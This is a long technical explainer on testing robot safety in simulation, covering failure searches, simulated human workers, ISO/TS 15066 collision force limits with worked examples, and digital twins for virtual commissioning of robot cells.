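A search for failures tends to find simulator errors that lower a policy's score, just as training tends to find errors that raise it. If simulated parts creep out of the gripper, the optimizer can produce hundreds of dropped parts that a real gripper would have held. Other false alarms come from impossible scenarios or from the way software detects a violation. Lesage and Alexander's simulation counted any contact between the arm and the worker as a collision, however gentle. They accepted such false alarms in order to miss fewer real hazards.

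False alarms take time to rule out, but someone can check them on the robot, while a failure that the search never reports goes unchecked. In ManiGuard's changed clutter scene, the robot broke safety rules only in the real trials. No search method could have found these violations in simulation, because the simulator didn't reproduce them.

A simulator can also misdirect the search. In VLA-Arena, one of the test suites in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, new positions reduce policy performance more than unfamiliar objects do, but the reverse is true on the real robot. A search in VLA-Arena would tend to concentrate on positions and could neglect unfamiliar objects, the more serious weakness in practice.

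Test scenarios can leave out something that matters because nobody thought of it. In physical tests reported in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 77.5 percent of trials without a mirror, 52.5 percent with an upright mirror and 27.5 percent with a mirrored tabletop, over four tasks with ten trials each. In block stacking, its success rate fell from 80 percent to zero on the mirrored tabletop. Engineers can add mirrors to a simulation once they know that mirrors matter. But if the handover robot's bench has a polished steel top and reflections aren't among the ten parameters, tests can cover every combination of those parameters and still miss this problem.

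### From "no failure found" to "safe"

Even if the simulator and the list of parameters were perfect, a search that finds no dangerous combination would not prove that none exists. Suppose one of the 1,048,576 combinations is dangerous. Ten thousand different combinations chosen at random have about a 1 percent chance of including it. An optimizer does much better than random sampling if the margin shrinks gradually as the search approaches the dangerous combination, but not if the margin stays large until the policy suddenly mistakes the worker's arm for a part.

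If engineers draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in use, and find no failures, they can put an upper bound on the simulated failure rate, as they would with real trials. A guided search gives no such bound because it chooses scenarios based on earlier results, not on how often they occur in use. Engineers can estimate how thorough a search is by planting known faults, as in the simulated car studies. A search that finds 19 of 20 planted faults deserves more trust than one that finds 5, but real faults may be harder to find.

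The number of failures found in a search doesn't give a failure rate. *FATE-VLA* reports in its abstract that GR00T's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%", but these figures are for the same policy on different choices of scenes. Neither figure applies to a workplace, since even the random scenes used seven objects at positions the researchers chose. Engineers need importance sampling, and the likelihoods it depends on, to get a failure rate from deliberately difficult tests.

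The failure count can also include the same fault many times. If the handover robot fails whenever the delay exceeds 0.35 seconds on an oily floor, a search can find 100 failures that differ only in lighting and clutter. Fixing that fault removes all 100, but a different fault that the search found only once may still injure the worker.

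## How are workers and bystanders simulated?

Simulated people range from a figure that slides along a fixed line to an avatar controlled by a real person. They can show whether a robot's safeguards work when someone is in the wrong place. They are much less useful for estimating how often that happens, because people behave differently around robots and most models don't capture the difference.

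### Paths, recordings and rules

The simplest simulated worker follows a fixed path at a fixed speed. Engineers could send one across the handover robot's route and check whether the base brakes in time. The simulated worker never hesitates or turns back, so the test covers only the paths the engineers thought of.

Recordings of real people look more natural. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) bases its test scenarios for mobile robots on real pedestrian data. Motion capture records whole-body movements such as bending and reaching. But if engineers replay a recording unchanged, the simulated person walks the same path even when a robot is standing on it.

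Rule-based walkers do react. In the social force model, introduced by Dirk Helbing and coworkers, a pedestrian's velocity v changes according to

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ f_people + Σ f_barriers

The first term returns the walker to a preferred speed v₀ in the direction e of the destination, over a time of about τ. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) explains that the other terms add up the effects of other pedestrians and of barriers. A common choice for each effect is a repulsion of A·exp(−d/B), where d is the distance and A and B are constants. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* describes the force, which is not a physical push, as the pedestrian's own motivation to speed up or slow down.

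Suppose a simulator treats a parked robot as another pedestrian, with a desired speed v₀ of 1.3 metres per second, a relaxation time τ of 0.5 seconds, a repulsion strength A of 10 metres per second squared and a repulsion range B of 0.3 metres. Someone walking straight at the robot stops 40 centimetres away, where the repulsion equals v₀/τ = 1.3/0.5 = 2.6 metres per second squared. A robot that is bad at avoiding people can therefore do well in this test, because the simulated people avoid it.

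ORCA, another common rule, has the same weakness. Each walker picks a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming everyone else will do their share of the avoiding. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) warns that relying on these two simplified models may cause problems when robots move from simulation to the real world. *Ratatouille* (2025) greatly reduces ORCA's safety margin to imitate people who are looking at their phones or deliberately challenging the robot. The imitation is rough, since someone absorbed in a phone may keep no margin at all until they look up.

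*HuNavSim* (2023) presents a simulator that gives each simulated pedestrian its own reactions to a robot. Its default behaviors were too limited for *SocRATES* (2024), which adds gestures and uses a language model to write each pedestrian's behavior. A simulated person can now wait for the robot to signal before moving. Such a test shows only how the robot copes with reactions that a programmer or a language model made up.

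Ergonomic digital humans mainly model the body, as jointed figures with realistic dimensions and limits on how far each joint bends. Planners use them to check posture and reach, such as whether a tall worker's hand can fit through an opening and touch the robot, but the figures don't predict whether anyone would put a hand there.

### Searching for dangerous behavior

A simulated worker who does everything correctly rarely exposes a faulty safeguard. Tom Huck and his colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology let a search program steer the worker towards accidents, a form of falsification. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger first tried this in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020), using a robot cell with three planted flaws. The search found the flaw in 28 or 29 of 30 runs, depending on the version, while random movement found it in 14.

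*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) later described a more detailed version. The worker has six walking actions, including standing still, and six upper-body postures, which makes 36 combined movements. Each lasts 0.2 seconds and a sequence contains eight, so there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences. Adding arm movements would make the number far larger, so the software instead tries possible joint angles of the arm whenever the robot is close, to see whether the hand could get past the barriers and touch the robot.

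The program, a Monte Carlo tree search, builds up a tree of the movements it has tried. In a situation s it either tries a new movement or repeats the known movement a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(N(s)/N(s, a))

Q is the average reward so far after that movement, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, and N(s, a) is the number of times the worker made that movement there. The second term favors movements that the program has rarely tried. A sequence earns a reward if the worker touches the robot while the robot is moving fast enough to exceed the force limit for the body part touched. Otherwise it earns a penalty, which is larger if the final situation was safer.

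People who had not worked on the method designed six cells, each with one flaw. The program had ten runs per cell, each run limited to 320 sequences. The table shows the average number of sequences needed to find the flaw, with the number of runs that missed it in brackets.

| Planted flaw | Tree search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Robot within reach of a feed opening | 16 | 37 |
| Sensor mat too narrow, so a worker can walk around it | 132 (1 missed) | 203 (4 missed) |
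| Speed limit low enough for the arms but not the head | 83 | 116 (1 missed) |
| Robot protrudes too close to a light curtain | 15 | 29 |
| Two scanner zones, each stopping only one of two robots | 69 | 174 (2 missed) |
| Speed limit that ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 | 71 |

The tree search was faster on average in every cell, although individual runs varied widely.

Workers also make mistakes in the order of their tasks. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) encoded a job in which the worker walks to a store, picks up a part, waits for a driverless vehicle to pass, walks back, puts the part down and waits again. Filling the six steps with any of the four kinds of action gives 4,096 orders, but only 266 are possible because a worker can't put down a part they aren't holding. Each order also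 has a walking speed and a spot on the table where the worker places the part.

The software first simulated the sequences of steps that differed least from the correct one, counting steps that were added, omitted, replaced or swapped. It then adjusted the speed and placement in the riskiest sequences to make them worse. With 500 simulated runs, it found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 runs, it found 16.9, compared with 17.2 for random search. The first stage used 180 of those 300 runs, which probably left too few for the second. But the hazardous sequences it found were somewhat closer to the correct one, so a worker may be more likely to cause them.

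Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, connected the control code of a factory transport robot to a simulation and trained a simulated worker by trial and error. The worker learned to cause a collision by using a gap between the robot's laser scanner fields. Training produced more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, but it found more types of collision in only four of nine setups and fewer in one.

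An earlier version of the reward added up the risk over time, so the simulated worker kept stepping in front of the robot to trigger an emergency stop, then stepping back to let it restart. Rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each run stopped this behavior.

None of these studies reproduced its hazards in a physical cell. The eight-movement sequences last 1.6 seconds, enough to walk about 2.6 metres, so the result depends on where engineers place the worker at the start. The search shows only what a worker could do, and Huck and his colleagues leave it to a person to decide whether a hazard is realistic.

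### People respond to the robot

On the first day, a worker may wait for the handover robot's arm to stop completely, but after a thousand uneventful deliveries may reach in while it is still slowing down. People also cut behind the base to save a few steps, pull out a jammed part without stopping the robot, or mistake a pause for the end of a movement. Recordings made at the bench before the robot arrived contain none of this behavior, and recordings from the robot's first week can't show habits that workers form months later.

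According to the review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), people move differently when a robot is present, and the change depends on the robot's body and behavior. In *Come Closer* (2023), people kept about 37 percent farther away from a robot receptionist with an extrovert personality than from one with an introvert personality. Data collected with one robot may therefore stop being valid after a software update changes the robot's behavior.

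Learned motion models can inherit this problem from their training data. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated people to hand over objects using recordings of people handing objects to other people. A simulated person can also match the averages in a recording and still behave absurdly. The same paper built eight simulated drivers and compared them with real traffic. On speed, acceleration and spacing, a driver that accelerated and steered at random matched the real data better than all three rule-based drivers, but it had a crash rate of 91 percent, while theirs was close to zero.

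*HRIBench* (2026) uses generated human motion to test collaboration with robots, but says it "should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation".

Real people can also take part in the simulation. *Habitat 3.0* (2023) describes a home simulator in which people control an avatar with a mouse and keyboard or a virtual-reality headset. This captures real decisions without risk of injury, but the person knows nothing can hit them. *Point of View* (2026), a virtual-reality study of robots among pedestrians, notes that a real robot's noise, physical presence and perceived danger might provoke stronger responses. To limit motion sickness, its pedestrians walked at 0.85 metres a second, about half the 1.6 metres a second that the safety standard ISO 13855 assumes for someone approaching a machine.

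*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared the two settings. Participants had to protect computer servers in two campus buildings from overheating and from actors playing hackers, with the help of patrolling robots. Fourteen people did this in the real buildings and another 14 did it on a screen. Each person completed three 15-minute trials. The researchers call the virtual campus a digital twin, although they don't describe updating it with measurements.

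In the last trial, scores for keeping hackers out averaged 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 on screen. The difference could easily be chance, but the groups were so small that the 95 percent interval, from about −0.03 to 0.09, doesn't rule out a real one. Workload was 70 out of 100 in the real buildings and 58 on screen, but this is weak evidence of a difference because the gap was not significant over all three trials. The kind of effort differed more clearly, as the real task was more physically demanding and the virtual one more mentally demanding.

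The participants also reached similar scores in different ways. In the real buildings, most stayed in a monitoring room and watched the screens, while those in the virtual buildings more often patrolled the server rooms, where the robots were. This comes from interviews and comments during the trials, not from measured positions. Even so, the virtual version could greatly overestimate how much time people spend near the robots.

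Virtual trials can also underestimate risk. Dallas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality.

A stricter way to check a model of behavior is to train a robot against it and then test whether real subjects respond to the robot as the model predicted. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) does this with live fish. One major mismatch was that the real fish varied more than the simulated ones. The same method would suit simulated workers, provided the trials ran long enough for real workers to form habits.

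### Who is missing?

Many models and experiments represent a healthy adult. In their 2020 study, Huck and colleagues took body dimensions from one test person who was 1.78 metres tall. Dallas and colleagues required participants to be 18 to 64 years old and able to walk at one metre a second, and excluded people with impaired hearing. Jiang and colleagues used only right-handed pairs for their handover models.

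A safeguard that works for this adult can fail for people of other sizes or in other positions. A wheelchair user's head is roughly level with a standing worker's chest, so a speed limit chosen for contact with the chest may be too high for the head. Small children can pass under a light beam and don't follow a work procedure, so simulating them takes more than shrinking the adult figure. A scanner beam 20 centimetres above the floor detects a standing worker's shins but passes over the outstretched arm of someone who has fallen.

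Falling is also fast. If a person 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, the head moves sideways at up to 2.7 metres a second. Real falls are usually less rigid, but a model that simulates only walking can't produce this motion.

### Worst-case or realistic?

Worst-case models avoid predicting what people will do. They assume that a person can move in any direction at a maximum speed, so after t seconds some part of the body could be anywhere within

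r = v_max·t + reach

If the handover robot needs half a second to detect someone and stop, a worker approaching at 1.6 metres a second with a reach of 0.79 metres could touch anything within 1.6 metres in that time. Under this model, the robot is safe if it always begins stopping before anyone is that close, whether the worker is tired, careless or new.

This protection reduces the robot's working time. If people enter the zone 400 times a shift and each stop takes three seconds, the robot loses 20 minutes, although hardly any of those people would have reached for it. Frequent stops also give workers a reason to bypass the safeguard. The model doesn't cover every case either, since someone who runs or falls can exceed the assumed speed.

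A realistic model might justify a smaller zone, because most people walk past without reaching in. The risk then depends on how often somebody reaches in. With 400 passes a shift and 250 shifts a year, a sudden reach in one pass out of 100,000 would happen about once a year, or ten times a year if habituation makes it ten times as common. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, engineers would have to observe about 300,000 passes without a sudden reach. That would take three years, and the staff, their habits or the robot's software would probably change in the meantime.

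For now, realistic models are better suited to estimating how often the robot stops unnecessarily, where a mistake wastes time, than to deciding how close it may come to people. Engineers can also use exhaustive and detailed models in sequence. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) first derives the behaviors that lead to unsafe states from a simplified formal model of the cell, then simulates them in detail to judge how dangerous they are. Any behavior that the formal model leaves out, such as climbing over a fence, is not simulated.

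## Can a simulated collision show that contact will not injure?

A simulated collision can show that a contact would be much too hard and give engineers a first speed limit for a robot that works near people, but it can't show on its own that a contact will be harmless. The standard formula has overestimated measured forces by half or more in some tests and underestimated them in others. Pressure, which matters when something small or hard-edged hits the body, is even harder to predict. Engineers therefore still measure contact force and pressure on the physical robot.

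### Pain limits for two kinds of contact

If the handover robot's arm bumps a worker standing in the open, the contact is transient, meaning the worker's body moves away and the force lasts a fraction of a second. Contact is quasi-static if the arm presses the worker against the bench, because the body can't recoil and the force may continue until the robot backs off.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, introduced force and pressure limits for each body region in both quasi-static and transient contact. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons in quasi-static contact and 280 in transient contact. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot cells, adopted these limits unchanged in its Annex M, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. ISO (2025) labels that annex informative, which makes it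 guidance rather than a requirement.

The limits mark the onset of pain, which normally comes before injury. Many of them come from a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults, which measured how much slow, steady (quasi-static) pressing caused pain at 29 places on the body. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes the test tool as having a small, flat metal face with edges rounded to a radius of 2 millimetres. Other limits come from searches of earlier injury data, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). The Mainz study didn't test impacts. For impacts, the specification multiplies the quasi-static limits, typically by two, because tissue tolerates more force for a short time.

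A force well below the limit is therefore good evidence that a blunt contact won't injure a healthy adult. It is weaker evidence for a child or a frail person. ISO 10218-2 also doesn't cover places open to the public. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, notes in a presentation that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow impacts to the head or neck.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The specification's collision model treats the robot and the body region as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. The body's effective mass, m_H, is the mass that moves with the struck region. The spring, with stiffness k, represents soft tissue.

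Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the body is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H) because momentum is conserved. The force peaks at that moment. By then the masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass. A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

F = v√(μk), so v_max = F_max/√(μk)

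Zanella and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter whether the body then bounces off, because the peak has already passed.

For the chest, the specification uses an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. If the handover robot's arm has an effective mass of 15 kilograms, then

μ = (15 × 40)/(15 + 40) = 10.9 kg

v_max = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s

At that speed, the force peaks 33 milliseconds after first contact, with the chest compressed by 11 millimetres.

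This result assumes that the worker can recoil. If the worker is trapped against the bench, the chest acts as an infinitely large mass, so μ rises to 15 kilograms. With the lower force limit of 140 newtons, the permitted speed falls to 0.23 metres a second. ISO/TS 15066 changes only the force limit for trapping, but Zanella and colleagues recommend changing the mass as well.

Engineers can also disagree about which kind of contact they are simulating. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines the two kinds inconsistently, sometimes by whether the body can recoil and sometimes also by how long the contact lasts. Many robots retreat as soon as they detect a collision. If such a robot briefly squeezes a hand against a table, the contact is quasi-static by the first definition but too short to be quasi-static by the second. With the specification's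 values for a hand (0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre) and a robot of 15 kilograms, the simple model gives very different speeds:

| Treatment of the squeezed hand | Body mass | Force limit | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, hand free to recoil | 0.6 kg | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Transient, hand held in place | infinite | 280 N | 0.26 m/s |
| Quasi-static | infinite | 140 N | 0.13 m/s |

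The first row is clearly wrong for a hand on a table, yet Kirschner and colleagues list it as a possible reading of the specification.

### What richer simulations add

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. An arm with 24 kilograms of moving parts and a 3-kilogram load comes to 15 kilograms in every posture. A multibody simulation can instead calculate the effective mass for each posture and direction:

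m_u = 1/(uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of contact, M holds the masses and inertias of the arm as before, and J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. m_u becomes very large when the joints can hardly move the contact point in direction u. If m_u were 30 kilograms in one posture, contact at the "safe" speed of 0.54 metres a second would produce 351 newtons, 25 percent over the limit.

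This calculation needs data that manufacturers don't always publish. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial robots and found reliable manufacturer data on joint masses for only one.

The simple model also leaves out the motors. Suppose the arm meets a trapped chest at 0.25 metres a second, and its controller holds that speed for 50 milliseconds before it reacts. The arm advances 12.5 millimetres, and the force reaches about 310 newtons. The simple formula gives 153 newtons because it assumes the arm coasts. A simulation that includes the controller can capture this only if the simulated delays and braking match the real ones. *Sim-to-Real* showed with Minitaur how easily a simulator can get these wrong.

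Padding acts as a second spring in series with the body. A pad as soft as the chest halves the combined stiffness and raises the permitted speed from 0.54 to 0.76 metres a second, but only while the pad can still compress. At 280 newtons it would need to compress by 11 millimetres. Once a thinner pad is flat, the force climbs as steeply as it would without padding. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) adds the stiffness and compressible thickness of a robot's skin to the ISO/TS 15066 model and reports more accurate predictions.

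The most detailed models divide the body into thousands of small pieces, called finite elements, with separate properties for skin, fat, muscle and bone. They can show how pressure spreads and how far each layer deforms, which a model that treats the body as a single spring can't. But each model describes one body, and tissue varies from person to person and across the body. The models also calculate stress and strain, not pain, so engineers still need volunteer studies to know what hurts.

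### Why pressure is harder to predict than force

A force of 280 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives an average pressure of 28 newtons per square centimetre. Over 1 square centimetre, the same force gives 280. For this reason ISO/TS 15066 has force limits for blunt surfaces and pressure limits for what DGUV (2019) calls semi-sharp ones. Zanella and colleagues note that the permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area. This holds only up to a certain area, beyond which the force limit determines the permitted speed.

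The peak pressure also can't be read from the average. When a hard ball presses into a soft elastic material, the peak pressure is proportional to F^(1/3)/R^(2/3), where F is the force and R is the ball's radius. A force that is 20 percent too high raises the peak by only 6 percent, but halving the radius raises it by 59 percent. Engineers therefore need to know the shape of the contact surface accurately, including screw heads, burrs and the corners of whatever the gripper is holding.

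Simulators are poor at predicting contact pressure. Many calculate forces at a few points between rigid bodies, so they have no contact area to divide the force by. They may also simplify the shape, as MuJoCo does when it replaces a mesh with its convex hull. Finite element models do give an area, but in elastic theory the pressure at a perfectly sharp edge on a rigid part is infinite, so the simulated peak keeps rising as engineers make the elements smaller. The peak settles only once they model the real edge's radius, which they have to measure.

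### Predicted and measured forces

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, drove two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a measuring device at different places in their workspaces. The force varied by more than 100 percent with position. It generally fell with distance from the robot's base and height above the table. The ISO/TS 15066 formulas significantly overestimated some forces, which only makes the robot slower than necessary, and underestimated others, which can make it dangerous.

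*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports measurements of 60 impacts at 0.4 metres a second. The average force was 98 newtons, or about 117 after a correction for foam on the measuring device. Two versions of the paper's model predicted 175 and 210 newtons, 50 and 79 percent more than the corrected average.

These predictions erred on the safe side, but the individual impacts varied widely. The corrected result was 117 ± 53 newtons. The average is below the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons, but the upper end of that range, 170 newtons, is well above it, so the average doesn't show that every impact stays below the limit.

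The 2022 experiments with robot skins covered 2,250 collisions on two collaborative robots and one conventional industrial robot. The researchers varied the padding, the stop settings, the direction of impact and the speed. They concluded that measurements at the actual installation are "indispensable", even though they had improved the formula.

All three studies compared predictions with measurements from an instrument rather than a person. They focused on force, so they provide little evidence of how well a simulation predicts pressure at an edge.

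### Measuring contact on the physical robot

The measuring device takes the place of the body part. A spring and a soft cover imitate the body's stiffness, a sensor records the force over time, and a thin film can record where the pressure is highest. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to calibrate the device, prepare and run a test, and analyze and report the readings. To test pinching and crushing, engineers fix the device on a rigid support where the body part would be trapped.

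Impacts on a free body part are more awkward, because a device bolted to a table can't recoil. ISO/PAS 5672 allows either a measuring unit that moves or a fixed one whose readings engineers convert by calculation. In the simple two-mass model, the conversion factor is

√(m_H/(m_R + m_H))

For the 15-kilogram robot, this factor is 0.85 for the chest and 0.20 for the hand. A reading of 265 newtons on the fixed device would become 52 newtons on a free hand. If the robot's effective mass were really 5 kilograms, the same reading would become 87 newtons, so even a physical measurement can depend heavily on a model.

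A physical collision test has the advantage of using the real motors, firmware, padding and brakes, so nobody has to model them. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) states that users must measure the impact of collaborative robots with suitable devices to verify compliance with the limits. The measurement has to cover the finished application. A US technical report on these tests, quoted by StandICT.eu, warns that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box", because the robot is only one component.

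A measurement covers only the contacts that someone thought to test. ISO/PAS 5672 gives no method for identifying which contacts to test, and it excludes friction and shearing from its scope.

### Finding the worst contact of a learned policy

A conventional robot program repeats the same path, so engineers can find its most dangerous points and take measurements at each one. A robot running a learned policy may reach the same bench faster the next time, with its elbow farther out or a heavier part in the gripper, and engineers can't measure every variation.

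Simulation helps engineers choose what to measure. At each step of a rollout, software can estimate the contact force as v√(μk) for points along the arm, the gripper and the carried part, without simulating a person or a collision. Engineers can then reproduce the moments with the highest estimated force on the measuring device. A force map could replace the formula. Svarny and colleagues built one that predicts force from distance, height and speed after a limited number of measurements, but it covers only downward movements.

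The policy could still cause a higher force than any seen in 10,000 rollouts. A hard limit has to come from something the policy can't override, such as a separate controller that caps the arm's speed. To protect a trapped chest in the posture where the effective mass is 30 kilograms, the cap has to be 0.16 metres a second, less than a third of the 0.54 calculated earlier. A cap that changes with the robot's posture and surroundings slows the robot less, but depends on more sensors and software.

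*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) tests a controller of this kind, called SARA shield, which limits the robot's energy at contact. The researchers measured forces in trapped contacts with several body-part settings and gripper shapes, and no force exceeded its limit. But they entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the test doesn't show what happens when the sensors lose sight of a person.

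The hardware can also provide the limit. Ferraro and colleagues describe a new class of robot in the 2025 standards, with at most 10 kilograms of moving mass, a top speed of 0.25 metres a second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. The machine must meet these limits without safety software, so they apply whatever the policy does. The 50-newton limit is for steady clamping, though, and with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, the simple model still gives a first peak of about 150 newtons on a trapped hand.

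The robot's load is harder to bound. If the arm carries 8 kilograms instead of the expected 3, the force on a free chest at 0.54 metres a second rises from 280 to 310 newtons. The load's shape matters far more. A speed cap based on blunt contact doesn't protect people if the policy can pick up a screwdriver as well as a cardboard box, so engineers also have to restrict what the robot may pick up.

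### Blades, hot parts and falling humanoids

ISO/TS 15066 covers blunt contact and, as Kirschner and colleagues explain, treats sharp contact as something to avoid in every case. At a 2016 conference reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot handling a knife would be an acceptable application. It probably would not, because even 10 newtons, a fourteenth of the chest's quasi-static limit, produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre when applied to a hundredth of a square centimetre. A blade also cuts by sliding, which a head-on collision model leaves out. ISO's draft standard *Safety of machinery* puts sliding contact in a separate group.

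Heat injures without any impact. A burn depends on the temperature, the material and the length of contact, so a hot bolt that gently touches a wrist could burn it and still pass any force test. ISO 10218-2 gives a hot metal bolt as an example of a small but harmful load, and refers to a separate standard for hot surfaces. It doesn't cover the hazards of loads such as molten metal or acid.

A falling humanoid is far outside the model's range. If a robot of TOCABI's size, 1.8 metres tall and 100 kilograms, toppled like a rigid pole onto a seated person, its head would be moving at 5.1 metres a second by the time it had dropped to 90 centimetres, about chest height. Its effective mass would be 33 kilograms, for which the permitted speed is 0.42 metres a second. The formula gives a chest compression of 14 centimetres, which is too large for a simple spring to represent. Engineers therefore need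 a body model valid for severe impacts. They also need a simulation of the whole fall, because a real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees and fall less rigidly.

Falls also undermine the usual safety response. A fixed arm can brake when it detects contact and hold its position, but a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors collapses, possibly onto the person it has just touched. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, and its analysis of standards found that they lag behind the technology.

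## What can a digital twin of a robot cell settle, and how is it kept accurate?

Engineers can use a simulated copy of a robot cell to find many faults before the physical cell runs, such as an arm that cannot reach the far corner of a crate or two machines that each wait for the other to finish. The copy is unreliable for predicting whether a gripper will hold a part, because that depends on contact forces. Its positions can also be millimetres out until someone measures the real cell, and those measurements go out of date as the cell warms up, wears and gets bumped.

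### Virtual commissioning, step by step

Virtual commissioning means testing a cell's control programs against a simulated cell before starting the physical one. Take a cell that packs the plastic food containers. A conveyor delivers one every 2.5 seconds, a light barrier detects it, and an arm places it in a crate. A programmable logic controller, an industrial computer, coordinates the machines. Every few milliseconds it reads its inputs, runs through its program and sets its outputs. (The figures for this cell are illustrations.)

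Engineers start by importing the geometry of the arm, gripper, conveyor, fences and crate from design files. Kibira and Shao (2023), in *Data Requirements for a Digital Twin of a Robot Workcell*, warn that manufacturers often supply models that show an arm's hollow links as solid. Solid links are harmless for checking reach, but a simulator that calculates mass from volume will make the arm far too heavy.

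The engineers then add behavior, such as joint limits, conveyor speed, the position of the light beam and the time the gripper takes to close. Next they connect the controller. In a setup described by the trade site hitech, one program turns the controller's signals into movements of simulated drives. It passes the axis positions to a second program, which moves 3D models of the robots and products. Simulated sensors send signals back.

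The controller can be the real device, in what is called a hardware-in-the-loop test, or an emulation on a computer. According to Siemens' *How to reduce week long commissioning times*, the emulated controller runs exactly the code that will later control the plant. Its timing can still differ from the real controller's. If two containers pass the light barrier at half a metre a second with a 4-millimetre gap between them, the beam is clear for 8 milliseconds. An emulation that reads its inputs every 5 milliseconds always registers the gap, but a real controller that reads them every 10 can miss it and count one container instead of two.

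Once the production program runs normally, the engineers inject faults. *Virtual Commissioning of Industrial Control Systems* (Schamp, Van De Ginste and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which the most frequent fault in control software was a missing reaction to an undefined state. For example, a packing program might start a pick when the light barrier changes from clear to blocked. If an operator stops the cell while a container is in the beam and then restarts it, the signal doesn't change and the arm waits forever. The engineers would then correct the program to check the beam at every restart, repeat the earlier tests and load the program into the physical controller.

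In many companies a person still has to watch and judge these runs, and can overlook a requirement. Schamp and colleagues propose automating this. The user draws the permitted states of each part of the cell and the permitted changes between them, and the software reports any other change as an error and saves a video. They built demonstrations in two commercial programs but had not yet measured the benefit. The software also reports no error for a dangerous change if the drawing permits it.

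### Which questions it answers well

| Question about the cell | Simulated answer | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Can the arm reach every position? | Reliable | The base or a fixture stands elsewhere in the real cell |
| Will the arm hit a fence or machine? | Reliable with ample clearance | Objects missing from the model |
| Does the program handle each order of events? | Reliable | Events that nobody simulated |
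| Does it interpret signals correctly? | Reliable | Wiring mistakes and different timing |
| Will the cell keep up with the conveyor? | Fairly reliable | Wrong delays in the gripper or network |
| Can it handle parts that vary? | Poor | Simulated parts are often identical |
| Will cables and hoses snag? | Poor | The model omits them or makes them rigid |
| Will the gripper hold the part? | Poor | Friction and stiffness that nobody measured |
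| Will the sensors detect every part? | Poor | Dirt, reflections and noise |

A digital twin's reliable answers come mostly from geometry and program code, which engineers can copy into the model. Its less reliable answers depend on properties engineers have to measure on real objects.

Cycle time falls between the two. According to hitech, the engineering company PIA Automation found during virtual testing that a robot as programmed would miss its intended cycle time, which is much cheaper to learn before the machines are in place. But suppose the simulated packing cycle takes 2.4 seconds, and the real gripper takes 0.1 seconds longer than modelled both to close and to open. The real cycle then takes 2.6 seconds, and the arm falls behind the conveyor by one container in every 26.

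A digital twin can reliably check a robot's reach and clearance, but the results are less certain when the robot runs a learned policy, because its path can change from run to run. Engineers then have to check reach and clearance over many rollouts instead of one.

Siemens has tried this workflow with a humanoid called HMND 01 Alpha at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that developers first built the robot's skills in simulation on Nvidia's platform. Siemens connected the robot to the factory's control systems, and it then carried out autonomous internal transport tasks beside existing production equipment. The report gives no success rates, so it is evidence that the workflow is feasible but doesn't show how well the simulation predicted the robot's behavior.

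Daniel Scuzzarello, a vice-president of the industrial software business at Siemens, which sells simulation software, told Exame that there is no reliable way to guarantee that a simulation will anticipate every situation on a real factory floor. He recommends further tests with real equipment under controlled conditions, and feeding the failures back into the digital model.

### How much time does it save?

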